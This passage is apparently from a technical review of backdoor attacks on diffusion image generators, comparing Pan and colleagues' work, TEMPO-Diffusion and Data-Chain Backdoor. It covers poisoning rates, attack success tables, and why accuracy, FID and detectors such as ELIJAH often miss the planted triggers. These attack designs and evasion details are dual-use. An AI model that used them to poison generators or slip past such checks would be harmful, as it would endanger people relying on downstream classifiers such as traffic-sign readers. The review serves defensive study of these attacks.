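| Caltech15, square | 1% | 96.1% | 1.5% | 99.8% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15, square | 5% | 99.9% | 10.4% | 99.7% | 89.6% |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 1% | 81.4% | 42.3% | 99.8% | 89.7% |
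| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 5% | 95.5% | 65.8% | 99.6% | 88.7% |

With 1% poison, the backdoor nearly disappeared in three of the four cases. In an earlier version of the study, which has slightly different figures, Pan and colleagues reported that ASR for the square on ImageNette fell from 87.1% to 0.65%, while accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. For Hello Kitty on Caltech15, ASR was still 47.7%.

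The classifiers trained on photographs were more accurate in every row, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the ones with the stronger backdoor. Among the classifiers trained on generated images, accuracy was a poor guide to the backdoor's strength. On ImageNette with 5% poison, two classifiers scored 94.9% and 95.0%, but one had an ASR of 52.5% and the other 10.8%.

Pan and colleagues attribute the loss of the backdoor to the labels. In the poisoned photographs, the trigger appears on churches and golf balls labelled "garbage truck". Only the trigger links these pictures to that label, so the classifier learns to follow the trigger and ignore the object. With 1% poison, the generator mostly puts the trigger on actual garbage trucks, so a classifier trained on the generated images can learn the class without the trigger, as with the marked birds in clean-label poisoning.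 There are also few generated images in which the trigger and the object point to different classes. The classifier therefore still recognises a church when the square is added to it.

This explanation also predicts that the backdoor will return as mismatched images become more common. That happened with the square on ImageNette, where ASR rose from 0.9% with 1% poison to 14.7% with 2% and 52.5% with 5%. Pan and colleagues did not report this test with 10% poison, where more than half of the "garbage truck" images were mismatched.

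The Caltech15 results fit less well. With the square and 5% poison, 52.8% of the generated "binoculars" images were marked and showed something else, compared with 33.8% of the "garbage truck" images on ImageNette. Yet ASR was 10.4%, a fifth of the ImageNette figure. Caltech15 is small, but a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason, since 150 marked photographs had been enough for an ASR of 99.9%. Perhaps the generator drew the square too inaccurately for the classifier to respond to the exact one. The Hello Kitty result on Caltech15 is puzzling because it is high, with 42.3% remaining even at 1% poison. Pan and colleagues do not explain either result.

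ASR also depended on the classifier. On ImageNette with the Hello Kitty trigger and 5% poison, ASR after training on generated images was 10.8% for ResNet-50, 50.6% for VGG-16 and 68.0% for DenseNet-121. With a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture, it was at most 3.2% for all three. On Caltech15, where the researchers tested only ResNet-50, the warping trigger still had an ASR of 30.5% at 1% poison and 51.6% at 5%. Regeneration therefore removed many of these backdoors, but not reliably.

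It also lowered accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points in the table. Pan and colleagues did not train a classifier on images from a clean generator for comparison, so the loss may come simply from using generated images. A developer who saw the loss would probably attribute it to that.

The protection from matching labels depends on the dirty-label design. When Pan and colleagues also tried clean-label poison, 82% of the generated images contained the trigger, all with the right object. They considered this too weak to count as poisoning in the usual sense and did not report training a classifier on the images. Lu and colleagues later showed that correctly labelled images with a trigger can pass on a backdoor.

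### Detectors worked better on generated images

Pan and colleagues also tested whether amplification makes poison easier to find. They used three existing detectors that examine how a backdoored classifier responds to an image. Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of the image that preserves the classifier's output, since a very small part suggests a trigger. STRIP blends the image with others and checks whether the prediction stays unusually certain. FCT transforms the image and measures how much the classifier's internal features change.

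The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned image a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They ran each detector on the original training set and on the same number of generated images. AUROC was higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons, with a median gain of about 0.05.

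The gains ranged from negligible to large. On ImageNette with Hello Kitty and 5% poison, STRIP rose from 0.873 to 0.990 and Cognitive Distillation from 0.561 to 0.766. On Caltech15 with the square and 5% poison, FCT rose only from 0.795 to 0.796. On ImageNette with Hello Kitty and 1% poison, Cognitive Distillation improved from 0.553 to 0.581 but was still little better than guessing.

Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger number of triggers, which they say strengthens the link between trigger and label. This is doubtful, because they describe using a classifier trained on the original poisoned photographs. More triggers in the generated set could not change what that classifier had learned, and AUROC does not depend on how common the poisoned images are. The individual marked images must have become easier to tell from clean ones, but the experiment does not show why.

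The need for such a classifier also limits who can use the result. Someone with the poisoned photographs can train one, but a developer who downloaded only the generator would have to train it on the generated images. On ImageNette with 1% poison, a classifier trained this way had an ASR of 0.9%, so the detectors would have had almost no backdoor to detect, even though the generator was still producing the trigger.

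## TEMPO-Diffusion: accuracy on real and synthetic test images

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, visible errors filled the poisoned class, and many classifiers trained on the images did not acquire the backdoor. TEMPO-Diffusion, an attack that Aiken and colleagues published in June 2026, reduces both problems for the attacker. The generator marks a limited share of the images in one class and leaves the other classes almost unchanged. Aiken and colleagues reported accuracy on two kinds of held-out images, attack success rate (ASR), and the change in FID for the same set of generators. In most tests the backdoor worked and the other measurements barely changed, but there were exceptions, especially on CIFAR-10.

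### Marked images from ordinary noise

As in BadDiffusion, a pattern in the noise triggers the generator's abnormal behaviour, but this pattern is small enough that ordinary noise triggers the behaviour fairly often. The backdoor therefore activates from time to time on the developer's own computer, without the attacker doing anything.

The generator's output then depends on the requested class. During training, the pattern appears with every class but leads to a marked image only for the victim class, so the generator learns to ignore it for the others. The pattern takes effect only partway through sampling, and until then the generator behaves like a clean one.

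If a request for the victim class produces a marked image with probability q, a developer who generates n images for each of K classes gets about qn marked images out of Kn, so the overall trigger rate is q/K. With the two main samplers, q ranged from 2.7% to 28.5%. Aiken and colleagues write that the attacker determines q, but this control seems loose, because generators with the same pattern size and timing covered the whole range. For other classes, the measured rate was 0.0% in all but one configuration, where it was 0.3%.

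### Three datasets and three attacks

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and two traffic-sign datasets, GTSRB and CALISA. GTSRB, a German benchmark, has 43 classes, ranging from 210 to 2,250 pictures each. Aiken and colleagues built CALISA from Mapillary, a collection of street-level photographs, and checked the pictures by hand. CALISA has 40 classes of Canadian and American signs, each with 1,000 training and 200 test pictures. On average, 39% of the pictures in a class come from Canada.

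The name stands for "Canada-Adjusted LISA". UCSD's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* covers 47 types of American sign, with 7,855 annotations on 6,610 video frames, some in greyscale. Aiken and colleagues object that LISA comes only from San Diego and that its classes are unbalanced. Twenty-three of their classes match classes in LISA, and these account for about two thirds of LISA's annotations.

TEMPO-Diffusion produced the training images by in-painting, in which the generator redraws a box inside an existing picture. The box surrounds the sign in the traffic-sign collections and covers all but a narrow border on CIFAR-10. The source pictures did not have to belong to the class requested. A developer using this method would still need some pictures to start from, whereas the developer in the earlier stop-sign example supplied only class names.

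The planted mark was a magenta square of 8 by 8 pixels, which covered a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.4% of a CALISA image. Aiken and colleagues chose a conspicuous mark because a program could count it easily, and they note that a real attacker could use a subtler one. Their results therefore show how the numerical checks respond, but give little evidence about whether a person would notice the mark.

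The three attacks differ in the object that appears with the square. Suppose the victim class is "stop sign". In the one-to-one attack, some requests for a stop sign produce one other kind of sign, such as a yield sign, with the square on it. In the all-to-one attack, the marked sign can belong to any other class. In the same-class attack, the marked sign is a stop sign. The developer labels all of these images "stop sign", so the same-class attack is clean-label poisoning and the other two are dirty-label.

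Aiken and colleagues say the one-to-one attack aims to make the classifier assign marked victim-class images to the other class. With the labels just described, a classifier would more naturally learn the reverse, that a marked yield sign is a stop sign. They describe the all-to-one attack in this reverse direction, with the classifier meant to assign any marked picture to the victim class. The generator's victim class is then the classifier's target class.

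The researchers trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 50,000 generated images for CIFAR-10, 43,000 for GTSRB and 40,000 for CALISA. They did this once with images from the DDPM sampler and once with images from DDIM, which they included because users are likely to prefer its speed. The table shows selected results, with ASR measured on the test set.

| Dataset and sampler | Generator | Victim-class images marked | FID change | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | ASR |
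|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | Clean | – | – | 77.29% | 84.10% | 11.60% |
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | One-to-one | 28.5% | +0.22 | 75.52% | 82.71% | 90.56% |
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | Same-class | 8.8% | +0.19 | 78.96% | 83.09% | 96.46% |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | Clean | – | – | 85.95% | 85.52% | 11.04% |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | One-to-one | 18.0% | +3.00 | 76.08% | 84.70% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | All-to-one | 11.7% | +1.76 | 74.38% | 80.78% | 69.40% |
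| GTSRB, DDPM | Clean | – | – | 99.58% | 98.22% | 3.86% |
| GTSRB, DDPM | Same-class | 11.5% | −1.00 | 99.40% | 98.31% | 28.37% |
| GTSRB, DDPM | All-to-one | 6.2% | −0.81 | 99.25% | 97.59% | 98.50% |
| CALISA, DDPM | Clean | – | – | 96.75% | 98.19% | 2.49% |
| CALISA, DDPM | One-to-one | 2.7% | −0.33 | 97.17% | 97.49% | 100.00% |
| CALISA, DDIM | Clean | – | – | 97.61% | 97.70% | 0.70% |
| CALISA, DDIM | One-to-one | 3.9% | −0.12 | 97.66% | 97.88% | 53.79% |

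### About 27 marked images in 40,000

The one-to-one attack on CALISA under DDPM gave the most striking result. At a rate of 2.7%, about 27 of the 1,000 images for the victim class contained the square, or 0.07% of the training set. The resulting classifier had an ASR of 100%. FID was 0.33 lower than for the clean generator, which nominally means better images. On the 8,000 test images, the backdoored classifier's accuracy was 97.49%, compared with 98.19% for the clean one, a difference of about 56 errors. On the validation images, the backdoored classifier did slightly better than the clean one.

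The figure of 27 is an estimate. All the published DDPM rates for the victim class are consistent with a sample of 512 images, so 2.7% probably means 14 of 512. With a sample of that size, the true number in the training set could plausibly be from about 15 to 45, which is still a tiny share.

This small number of images can be enough because each one shows the wrong sign, and only the square connects it with its label. The other 39 classes contain almost no magenta squares, so the square also predicts the class almost perfectly. In Pan and colleagues' weakest poisoning, by contrast, most of the marked images showed the right object, so the mark was not their only connection to the label.

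However, the number of marked images did not reliably predict the strength of the backdoor. Under DDIM, the same generator marked 3.9% of the victim class, or about 39 images, but ASR was only 53.79%. On GTSRB under DDPM, the all-to-one attack marked a smaller share of the victim class than the one-to-one attack (6.2% against 22.3%) but had a higher ASR (98.50% against 80.32%). Aiken and colleagues report a single figure for each configuration and don't indicate how much it would vary if they repeated the training. With only a few dozen marked images, it might vary a lot.

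The same uncertainty applies to the 0.7-point loss in test accuracy. Switching the clean generator from DDPM to DDIM lowered the CALISA score by 0.49 points, not much less. Under DDIM, all three poisoned CALISA generators produced classifiers within 0.2 points of the clean one, and two scored slightly higher.

Checking results by class did not expose these backdoors, although it could have exposed the one in *BadNets*. Aiken and colleagues published confusion matrices for the classifiers trained on DDIM images, showing how often each classifier gave each label to images of each class. On unmarked images, most predictions were correct in every class shown, and the errors were mainly between similar classes such as cats and dogs. The matrices for traffic signs showed only some of the classes.

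### Telling the real test set from the synthetic one

Aiken and colleagues do not state outright where their two sets of held-out images, "validation" and "test", come from. The validation set is almost certainly synthetic and the test set real. In the clean CIFAR-10 results under DDPM, the classifier scored 77.29% on the validation images and 84.10% on the test images. Two random samples of the same photographs would give nearly equal scores, so the sets must come from different sources. The synthetic set should be the validation set, because the classifier trained on generated images and validation images normally come from the same source as the training images.

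It may seem odd that a classifier should do better on photographs than on the kind of image it learned from. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) offers some help. It introduced a collection of CIFAR-10-like images made with a clean DDPM generator and compared classifiers trained on 50,000 images of either kind:

| ResNet-18 trained on | Error on real CIFAR-10 | Error on generated images |
|---|---|---|
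| Real CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| Generated images | 11.0% | 10.6% |

Even the classifier trained on photographs made almost twice as many errors on generated images. Some generated images are presumably ambiguous, and some carry the wrong label. A classifier with 98.5% accuracy assigned the labels in that collection. In TEMPO-Diffusion, the label is the class the user requested, and the generator may fail to produce that class more than 1.5% of the time, particularly when it has to redraw part of a picture from another class.

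Accuracy on a synthetic set therefore depends on both how well the classifier recognises objects and how reliably the generator draws what the user asks for. If the generator is poisoned, the backdoor can also raise the score, because a marked yield sign labelled "stop sign" counts as correct when the classifier calls it a stop sign. In the CALISA example, only about 0.07% of the validation images would carry the square, so this effect cannot explain why the poisoned generator's classifier scored 0.42 points higher. That difference is more likely to be ordinary variation.

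Three datasets, three attacks and two samplers give 18 comparisons between a poisoned generator and a clean one. Classifiers trained on the poisoned generator's images were more accurate on the synthetic test set in four comparisons and on the real test set in three. A developer choosing between generators by accuracy would usually have picked the clean one, but the difference was often less than a percentage point.

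On CIFAR-10 under DDIM, ASR was 12 to 18 points lower on photographs than on generated images. For the same-class attack, it was 49.20% on photographs and 67.47% on generated images. On CALISA, the two figures were always within six points of each other, and for the same-class attack on GTSRB, ASR was higher on photographs. The backdoor therefore carried over to real images in most cases, but testing only on generated images would have overstated its success on CIFAR-10.

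### Two different baselines for lost accuracy

Aiken and colleagues write that poisoning lowered CIFAR-10 test accuracy by about 12% across attack types, but their table lists losses of 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points under DDPM and 0.8 to 4.7 under DDIM. The two sets of figures seem to use different baselines.

The losses in the table are relative to the clean-data row, where the scores differ between DDPM (84.10%) and DDIM (85.52%). A classifier trained on photographs would not depend on the sampler, so the baseline must be a classifier trained on a clean generator's images.

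The 12% makes sense if it is measured against a classifier trained on photographs, though the table has no such classifier. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way on real CIFAR-10 images reached 95.0%. The three poisoned DDPM scores are 12.3, 11.9 and 12.2 points lower.

On this reading, about 11 of the 12 points lost come from replacing photographs with generated images, and about one comes from the poison. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* found a six-point loss from the same replacement with no attacker, though with a smaller network and a different way of generating images. A developer who switched to synthetic data would expect some loss and have little reason to attribute the extra point to an attack.

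Aiken and colleagues report an accuracy loss below 2% in all configurations for the two traffic-sign datasets. Two of their own results, both on GTSRB under DDIM, slightly exceed that. The one-to-one attack lowered accuracy by 2.09 points and the all-to-one attack by 2.21.

### Where accuracy and FID reacted

The clearest change was on CIFAR-10 under DDIM. The clean generator's classifier scored 85.95% on synthetic validation images, while the poisoned generators' classifiers scored 76.08% (one-to-one), 78.18% (same-class) and 74.38% (all-to-one). Accuracy on real images fell much less, by 0.82, 3.24 and 4.74 points in the same order, and FID rose by 3.00, 3.16 and 1.76.

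Validation accuracy probably dropped because the attack made the generator worse in general when used with DDIM, so that its images matched the requested classes less well. The marked images alone cannot explain the drop. In the one-to-one attack, they made up 18.0% of one class out of ten, which is only 1.8% of all images, yet accuracy fell by almost ten points. In the same-class attack, they even had correct labels. If the generator did get worse in general, the checks detected a side effect of the attack, and a developer who investigated would have found somewhat poorer images without necessarily suspecting a backdoor.

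The drop is also visible only in comparison with the clean generator's 85.95%. Under DDPM, even the clean generator's classifier scored 77.29% on validation images. A developer who had only the poisoned one-to-one generator and tried both samplers would have seen 75.52% and 76.08%, which don't look wrong.

Aiken and colleagues call the effect on FID negligible in all cases. That is fair for CALISA, where FID changed by less than 0.4 with either sampler, but questionable for CIFAR-10 under DDIM, where it rose by 3. They published only the changes in FID, so the relative size of that rise is unknown. It would be large compared with the FID of about 5.9 for Pan and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model.

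FID changed more on GTSRB with four other fast samplers (DPM-Solver, DPM-Solver++, DEIS and UniPC), rising by 4.61 to 6.30 in all 12 combinations of sampler and attack. Under DDPM, the same generators had scored about one point better than the clean one. On CIFAR-10, the changes with these four samplers ranged from −0.04 to +2.32.

The generators still produced the square with all four samplers. On GTSRB, it appeared in 3.1% to 20.3% of victim-class images, about the same range as before. The choice of sampler changed FID far more than it changed how often the square appeared. A developer could use these rises in FID as a warning only with a reliable score for a clean generator that used the same sampler. Aiken and colleagues had trained such a generator themselves. They did not train classifiers on the images from these four samplers, so it is unknown whether the backdoor would have carried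 over to a classifier.

### Weaker and less selective attacks

The same-class attack, which leaves no wrong labels to find, was much weaker on traffic signs:

| Dataset | Same-class ASR, DDPM | Same-class ASR, DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.46% | 49.20% |
| GTSRB | 28.37% | 17.62% |
| CALISA | 64.36% | 28.56% |

The traffic-sign results fit what Turner and colleagues found about clean-label poisoning, since traffic signs are easy to recognise without the square mark (clean classifiers reached about 98% accuracy on them). CIFAR-10 was harder for these classifiers, and the mark covers more of each picture, so it may have been the more useful clue. That would explain the 96.46% ASR under DDPM, but not why ASR was only about half as high under DDIM, where a slightly larger share of images was marked.

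The one-to-one attack was supposed to affect only marked pictures of a single class, but the confusion matrices showed that it often changed the predictions for marked pictures of other classes too. Aiken and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet suitable for one-to-one backdoors in classifiers. A likely reason is that the training images hardly ever show the square on a correctly labelled sign of a third class, so the classifier doesn't learn that the square should matter only on one kind of sign.

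The clean classifiers' ASRs under DDPM suggest that the researchers calculated ASR for the one-to-one attack using marked test pictures from every class. If so, the 100% on CALISA means that the square sent pictures of any sign to the same class, so the attack was not selective at all. It would still endanger drivers, because a car using the classifier would misread every marked sign.

### Searching the generator for its noise pattern

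A defender who has the generator's weights can try to reconstruct the noise pattern. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, introduced a method for this that needs no real images. In the earlier attacks, adding the attacker's pattern to the starting noise shifts the network's noise estimates in the direction of the pattern. The method, ELIJAH, therefore searches for a pattern τ that produces such a shift, by minimizing

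||E[ε̂(ε + τ, T)] − λτ||

where ε is ordinary noise, ε̂ is the network's estimate, T is the first sampling step and E is the average over many draws of noise. The number λ is the assumed strength of the shift, which An and colleagues set to 0.5 for DDPM models. The program then adds the recovered pattern to fresh noise and generates a batch of images. If they are nearly identical and free of noise, the generator probably has a backdoor.

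An and colleagues tested this on 296 backdoored and 151 clean models. Detection accuracy averaged close to 100% and was at least 98% for every combination of attack and model type. However, all three attacks tested needed a trigger in the input noise. The researchers also tried an attacker who knew about the defence and trained the generator to evade it, but this training failed to implant the backdoor.

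Aiken and colleagues adapted ELIJAH to their own generators. For each dataset and each of four values of λ, they ran 15 searches, five for each type of attack. After each search, they generated 512 images with the recovered pattern and counted the magenta squares. A search was successful if the square appeared more often than it did on average under ordinary DDIM sampling, which was 13.30% for CIFAR-10, 13.53% for GTSRB and 10.67% for CALISA. The table gives the number of successes, with the average increase in the rate in brackets.

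| λ | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CALISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 (+21.05 points) | 11 of 15 (+12.12) |
| 0.50 (original) | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 (+20.65) | 12 of 15 (+12.77) |
| 0.75 | 1 of 15 (+6.01) | 15 of 15 (+16.21) | 13 of 15 (+21.54) |
| 1.00 | 6 of 15 (+32.63) | 13 of 15 (+59.81) | 12 of 15 (+39.01) |

At the original setting, ELIJAH failed every time on CIFAR-10 and succeeded every time on GTSRB. Timing may partly explain the failures, since ELIJAH examines only the first sampling step and the TEMPO-Diffusion pattern takes effect later. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern also takes effect later in the GTSRB generators.

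The criterion for success was also lenient in some cases, because the ordinary rates are averages over the three attacks and some generators were already above the average. On CALISA, the same-class and all-to-one generators marked 13.3% and 14.8% of victim-class images without any recovered pattern, so a useless pattern could have passed the 10.67% threshold. The average increases on GTSRB are too large for this to matter much. At the original setting, about a third of the images carried the square.

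Aiken and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is the amount of computing and inspection required. ELIJAH searches one class at a time, so a defender who does not know which class is the victim has to search them all. On GTSRB, five searches for each of 43 classes, with 512 images each, would produce about 110,000 images at a single value of λ, more than twice as many as in the classifier's training set. Someone would then have to look through them, because the defender, unlike the researchers, does not know which mark to program a computer to count. The argument is stronger for subtle marks than for the one they tested, a bright magenta square that would be obvious from a single page of thumbnails if it appeared in a third of the pictures. The computing cost may also be acceptable to a company that makes safety-critical software.

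TEMPO-Diffusion does not test two other defences, Diff-Cleanse and UFID, which look for generated images that are unusually similar to one another. It argues that its attack produces marked pictures too varied for these defences to detect. This is plausible, but all the marked pictures share the same square in the same place, and only a test could show whether that makes them similar enough to be detected.

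## Data-Chain Backdoor: correctly labelled images that carry a trigger

In TEMPO-Diffusion's same-class attack, every marked image kept its correct label, and the backdoor was weak on traffic signs. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, published in December 2025 and later revised, Lu and colleagues also used only correctly labelled images, but compensated for their weaker effect by poisoning more of them. In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, every picture of one class in the generator's training set carried the trigger. The strongest resulting backdoor worked on 99.61% of triggered photographs, while the generator's FID and the classifier's accuracy stayed within half a point of the clean values.

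### How the trigger reaches the classifier

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to mistake other pictures for aeroplanes when they carry the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to every aeroplane in the generator's training set, without changing the labels or the other classes. The generator learns the trigger as part of what an aeroplane looks like. When a developer later requests pictures of each class, the generator adds the trigger to the aeroplanes but not to the cats or ships.

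The developer then trains a classifier on the generated pictures and some photographs. In this training set, the trigger appears only in pictures of aeroplanes, so it is a very reliable cue for that class. The classifier learns the trigger along with the ordinary features of aeroplanes, and later classifies a cat picture that contains the trigger as an aeroplane.

The real photographs in the training set help to hide the backdoor. Lu and colleagues mixed real and generated images in equal numbers, so half of the aeroplanes had no trigger. The classifier still had to learn to recognise plain aeroplanes, which protected its accuracy on clean images. Assuming that the generator put the trigger into every aeroplane it produced, images with the trigger made up 5% of the training set.

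### Results on CIFAR-10

Lu and colleagues used five triggers: SIG, LC, Narcissus, COMBAT and U-COMBAT. LC, an attack by Turner and colleagues, makes the marked pictures harder to recognise. SIG adds a wave of lighter and darker stripes across the whole picture. Both work well without a generator. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) reports attack success rates (ASRs) of 99.92% for LC and 98.08% for SIG after training on poisoned CIFAR-10 photographs.

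The table covers SIG, Narcissus and COMBAT, which Lu and colleagues chose to represent the main kinds of clean-label trigger. Narcissus uses a pattern designed to resemble the features of the target class, and COMBAT uses a trained network to adapt its pattern to each picture. The photographs column gives results for a classifier trained directly on poisoned photographs, with the same overall share of poison. Accuracy and FID are for the route through the generator, except in the first row, where accuracy is for clean photographs alone.

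| Trigger | Share of target class marked | Accuracy | ASR, photographs | ASR, through the generator | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.80% | – | – | 9.03 |
| SIG | All | 94.20% | 96.80% | 99.61% | 9.47 |
| SIG | Half | 94.36% | 91.43% | 76.30% | 9.42 |
| Narcissus | All | 94.15% | 98.79% | 63.29% | 9.01 |
| Narcissus | Half | 94.20% | 97.88% | 58.61% | 9.05 |
| COMBAT | All | 94.30% | 97.72% | 75.03% | 8.99 |
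| COMBAT | Half | 94.58% | 93.28% | 63.51% | 9.02 |

FID rose by 0.44 for SIG and hardly changed for Narcissus and COMBAT. The generator weakened Narcissus by about a third and COMBAT by about a quarter, but with both attacks the classifier still assigned well over half of the triggered photographs to the target class. By contrast, regeneration had almost completely removed many of Pan and colleagues' backdoors.

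SIG worked slightly better through the generator than with photographs. This may be because Lu and colleagues generated the images with guidance, which would strengthen the stripes along with the other features of the class. But the gain is under three percentage points, so it could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

### Why coarse patterns survive better

To see when the trigger appears, Lu and colleagues ran their generators with between 1 and 50 DDIM sampling steps. With three or five steps, the trigger's pattern was already visible in pictures of the target class, although the object had barely formed. A clean generator produced only unstructured noise with the same number of steps. With more steps, the pattern became less conspicuous and the picture looked more natural. Lu and colleagues show this through example pictures and report no measurement of the pattern's strength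 at each stage.

Diffusion models generally draw coarse features before fine ones. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, explain why by splitting images into components that range from broad shapes to fine detail. When training mixes noise into a picture, the strength of component i relative to the noise at step t is

signal-to-noise ratio = a_t · C_i / (1 − a_t)

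Here a_t is the share of the original picture defined earlier, and C_i is the variance of that component across images. In natural images, C_i is orders of magnitude larger for coarse components than for fine ones. When a_t is 0.5, for example, a coarse component with a variance of 100 is a hundred times as strong as the noise, while a fine one with a variance of 1 is as strong as the noise. The noise therefore obscures fine detail first. Sampling reverses the process, so it restores fine detail last and in fewer steps.

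The fine detail is also less accurate. Sampling treats each small denoising step as a draw from a Gaussian distribution. On CIFAR-10, Falck and colleagues found that the true distribution deviated from a Gaussian about 60 times as much for a fine component as for a coarse one. A simple classifier could tell generated images from real ones using two statistics of their fine detail. A trigger made of fine detail therefore depends on what the generator reproduces least accurately. SIG's stripes depend on it much less because they are several pixels wide.

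However, the stripes are also stronger, changing a pixel's brightness by up to 2.5 times as much as Narcissus's pattern and four times as much as COMBAT's. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of coarseness from that of strength. Strength alone doesn't explain which patterns survived better, because COMBAT's is the faintest of the three and still survived better than Narcissus's.

Consistency from picture to picture may matter too. In *DiffusionShield*, Cui, Ren and colleagues (2023) studied hidden marks that let artists prove a generator was trained on their work. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pictures with two existing kinds of mark that vary from picture to picture. The model hardly reproduced one, and it reproduced the other only partially, even when that mark heavily distorted the pictures. In another test, a detector found the marks in generated images more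 often when the marks were more alike. This fits SIG's success, since SIG adds identical stripes to every picture. It doesn't fit the results for COMBAT and Narcissus, because COMBAT adapts its pattern to each picture and should have done worse than Narcissus.

Some generators can reproduce fine marks hidden in their training images. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025), Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues hid a signature in CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a diffusion model on them. A detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate found the signature in 82.5% of that model's images, and in 82.2% of the images from a second model trained on the first model's output.

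Those two models worked directly on pixels, as did Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 generator. When Meintz and colleagues repeated the test with Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed form of the picture, the signature disappeared. Compressing and expanding a marked picture removed the signature even before training. Stable Diffusion did not reproduce it even after 800 training passes over a single marked picture. A faint trigger is therefore less likely to survive in the larger generators that most developers would download.

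Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, give a different reason for weak triggers: a clean classifier still recognises a generated image's class too easily with the trigger added.

### When only half of the class is marked

Lu and colleagues also trained generators on data in which only half of the target class carried the trigger. The attack success rate through the generator fell from 99.61% to 76.30% for SIG, by 11.5 points for COMBAT, and by 4.7 points for Narcissus.

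Part of the decline comes from the smaller share of marked pictures in the classifier's training set, which fell from 5% to 2.5%. The same reduction also lowered ASR when the classifier learned directly from photographs, but only by 5.4 points for SIG, 4.4 for COMBAT and 0.9 for Narcissus, so the generator must have weakened the backdoor further.

This is likely because the trigger is no longer a fixed part of the class. If every aeroplane in the training data has stripes, the generator can draw stripes whenever an aeroplane is requested. If only half have them, it has to produce some pictures with stripes and some without, and the starting noise gives little indication of which to draw. A network trained to minimize squared error then predicts the average of the possibilities, which here is stripes at half strength. Sampling should settle on one or the other as the picture takes shape, but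 an imperfect network may stop in between. The classifier would then train on fainter stripes than the attacker uses later.

Lu and colleagues' figures are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Counting how many of the generated aeroplanes have clear stripes, faint stripes or none would test it. The count would also show whether guidance raises the trigger rate above one half, as it raised the rate for Pan and colleagues' garbage trucks.

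### The right baseline for accuracy

In the CIFAR-10 table, every classifier trained with images from a poisoned generator was more accurate than the one trained on clean photographs alone. Lu and colleagues conclude that their attack preserves or improves accuracy, and a developer comparing results before and after adding generated data would see the same thing. But the generated images also doubled the size of the training set, which probably accounts for the improvement. Measuring the effect of the poison requires comparing a poisoned generator with a clean one.

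The experiment on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, includes this comparison:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs alone | 82.4% |
| Photographs and images from a poisoned generator | 84.4% |
| Photographs and images from a clean generator | 86.2% |

Clean generated images raised accuracy by 3.8 points and poisoned ones by 2.0, so poisoning reduced the gain by 1.8 points, or nearly half. A developer without the clean-image result for comparison would have seen a 2.0-point improvement and kept the generator.

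The estimate of 1.8 points is imprecise. All three accuracies are consistent with a test set of 500 photographs, the size of ImageNet's standard validation set for ten classes at 50 per class. If that was the test set, the difference is nine photographs and could be due to chance.

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues gives firmer evidence that the poison lowers accuracy. It used CLIP, the network mentioned earlier for comparing image content, which can also match images to descriptions. Without further training, CLIP classified 71.57% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Lu and colleagues then trained only its final layer, using 2,000 generated images per class and no photographs. Accuracy rose to 82.95% with images from a clean generator and to between 81.55% and 81.74% with images from the poisoned ones. This gap of 1.2 to 1.4 points appeared with all three triggers, and on 10,000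 test photographs it is larger than chance would usually produce.

This loss may have come mainly from the target class. With no photographs in the training set, the classifier would have seen few or no pictures of that class without the trigger. If the entire loss came from that class, one of ten, its accuracy would have dropped by 12 to 14 points. Anyone who checked each class separately might notice that drop, but Lu and colleagues reported only the overall accuracy.

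The triggers also ranked differently in the CLIP experiment, where Narcissus had the highest ASR at 73.91%, followed by COMBAT at 64.51% and SIG at 60.28%. Training left most of CLIP unchanged, so the classifier could use a trigger only if CLIP already responded to it. A pattern designed to resemble the features of a class would therefore have an advantage over plain stripes. How well a trigger survives generation does not by itself determine how strong the backdoor will be.

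### A failed attack with a poor FID

Lu and colleagues needed 393 hours of processor time to train a generator from scratch on 200 ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on ten classes took one hour on a less powerful processor, about one-twentieth of the time per class. An attacker would therefore probably prefer to start from a public model and upload the altered version.

Simple fine-tuning on marked pictures failed, however. The backdoor had an ASR of only 2.5%, and the generator's FID was 79.21. Pan and colleagues' clean Stable Diffusion model scored 22.9 on ImageNette, which also consists of ten ImageNet classes, although the two teams may have used different numbers of images and different reference photographs. A developer who computed FID might well have rejected this generator for its poor image quality, but the backdoor hardly worked anyway.

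Stable Diffusion's compression may have removed much of the trigger, as it removed the signature in the experiment by Meintz and colleagues. After Lu and colleagues changed the training objective and how they processed the trigger, the fine-tuned generator preserved the pattern much better. The failure of the simple version therefore gives developers little protection against a more careful attacker.

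### An Inception Score higher than that of real photographs

One image-quality measure did change on CIFAR-10. The Inception Score was 10.03 for the clean generator. The poisoned ones scored as follows:

| Trigger | Half of target class marked | All of target class marked |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 13.18 | 16.01 |
| COMBAT | 11.59 | 13.39 |
| Narcissus | 10.95 | 11.98 |

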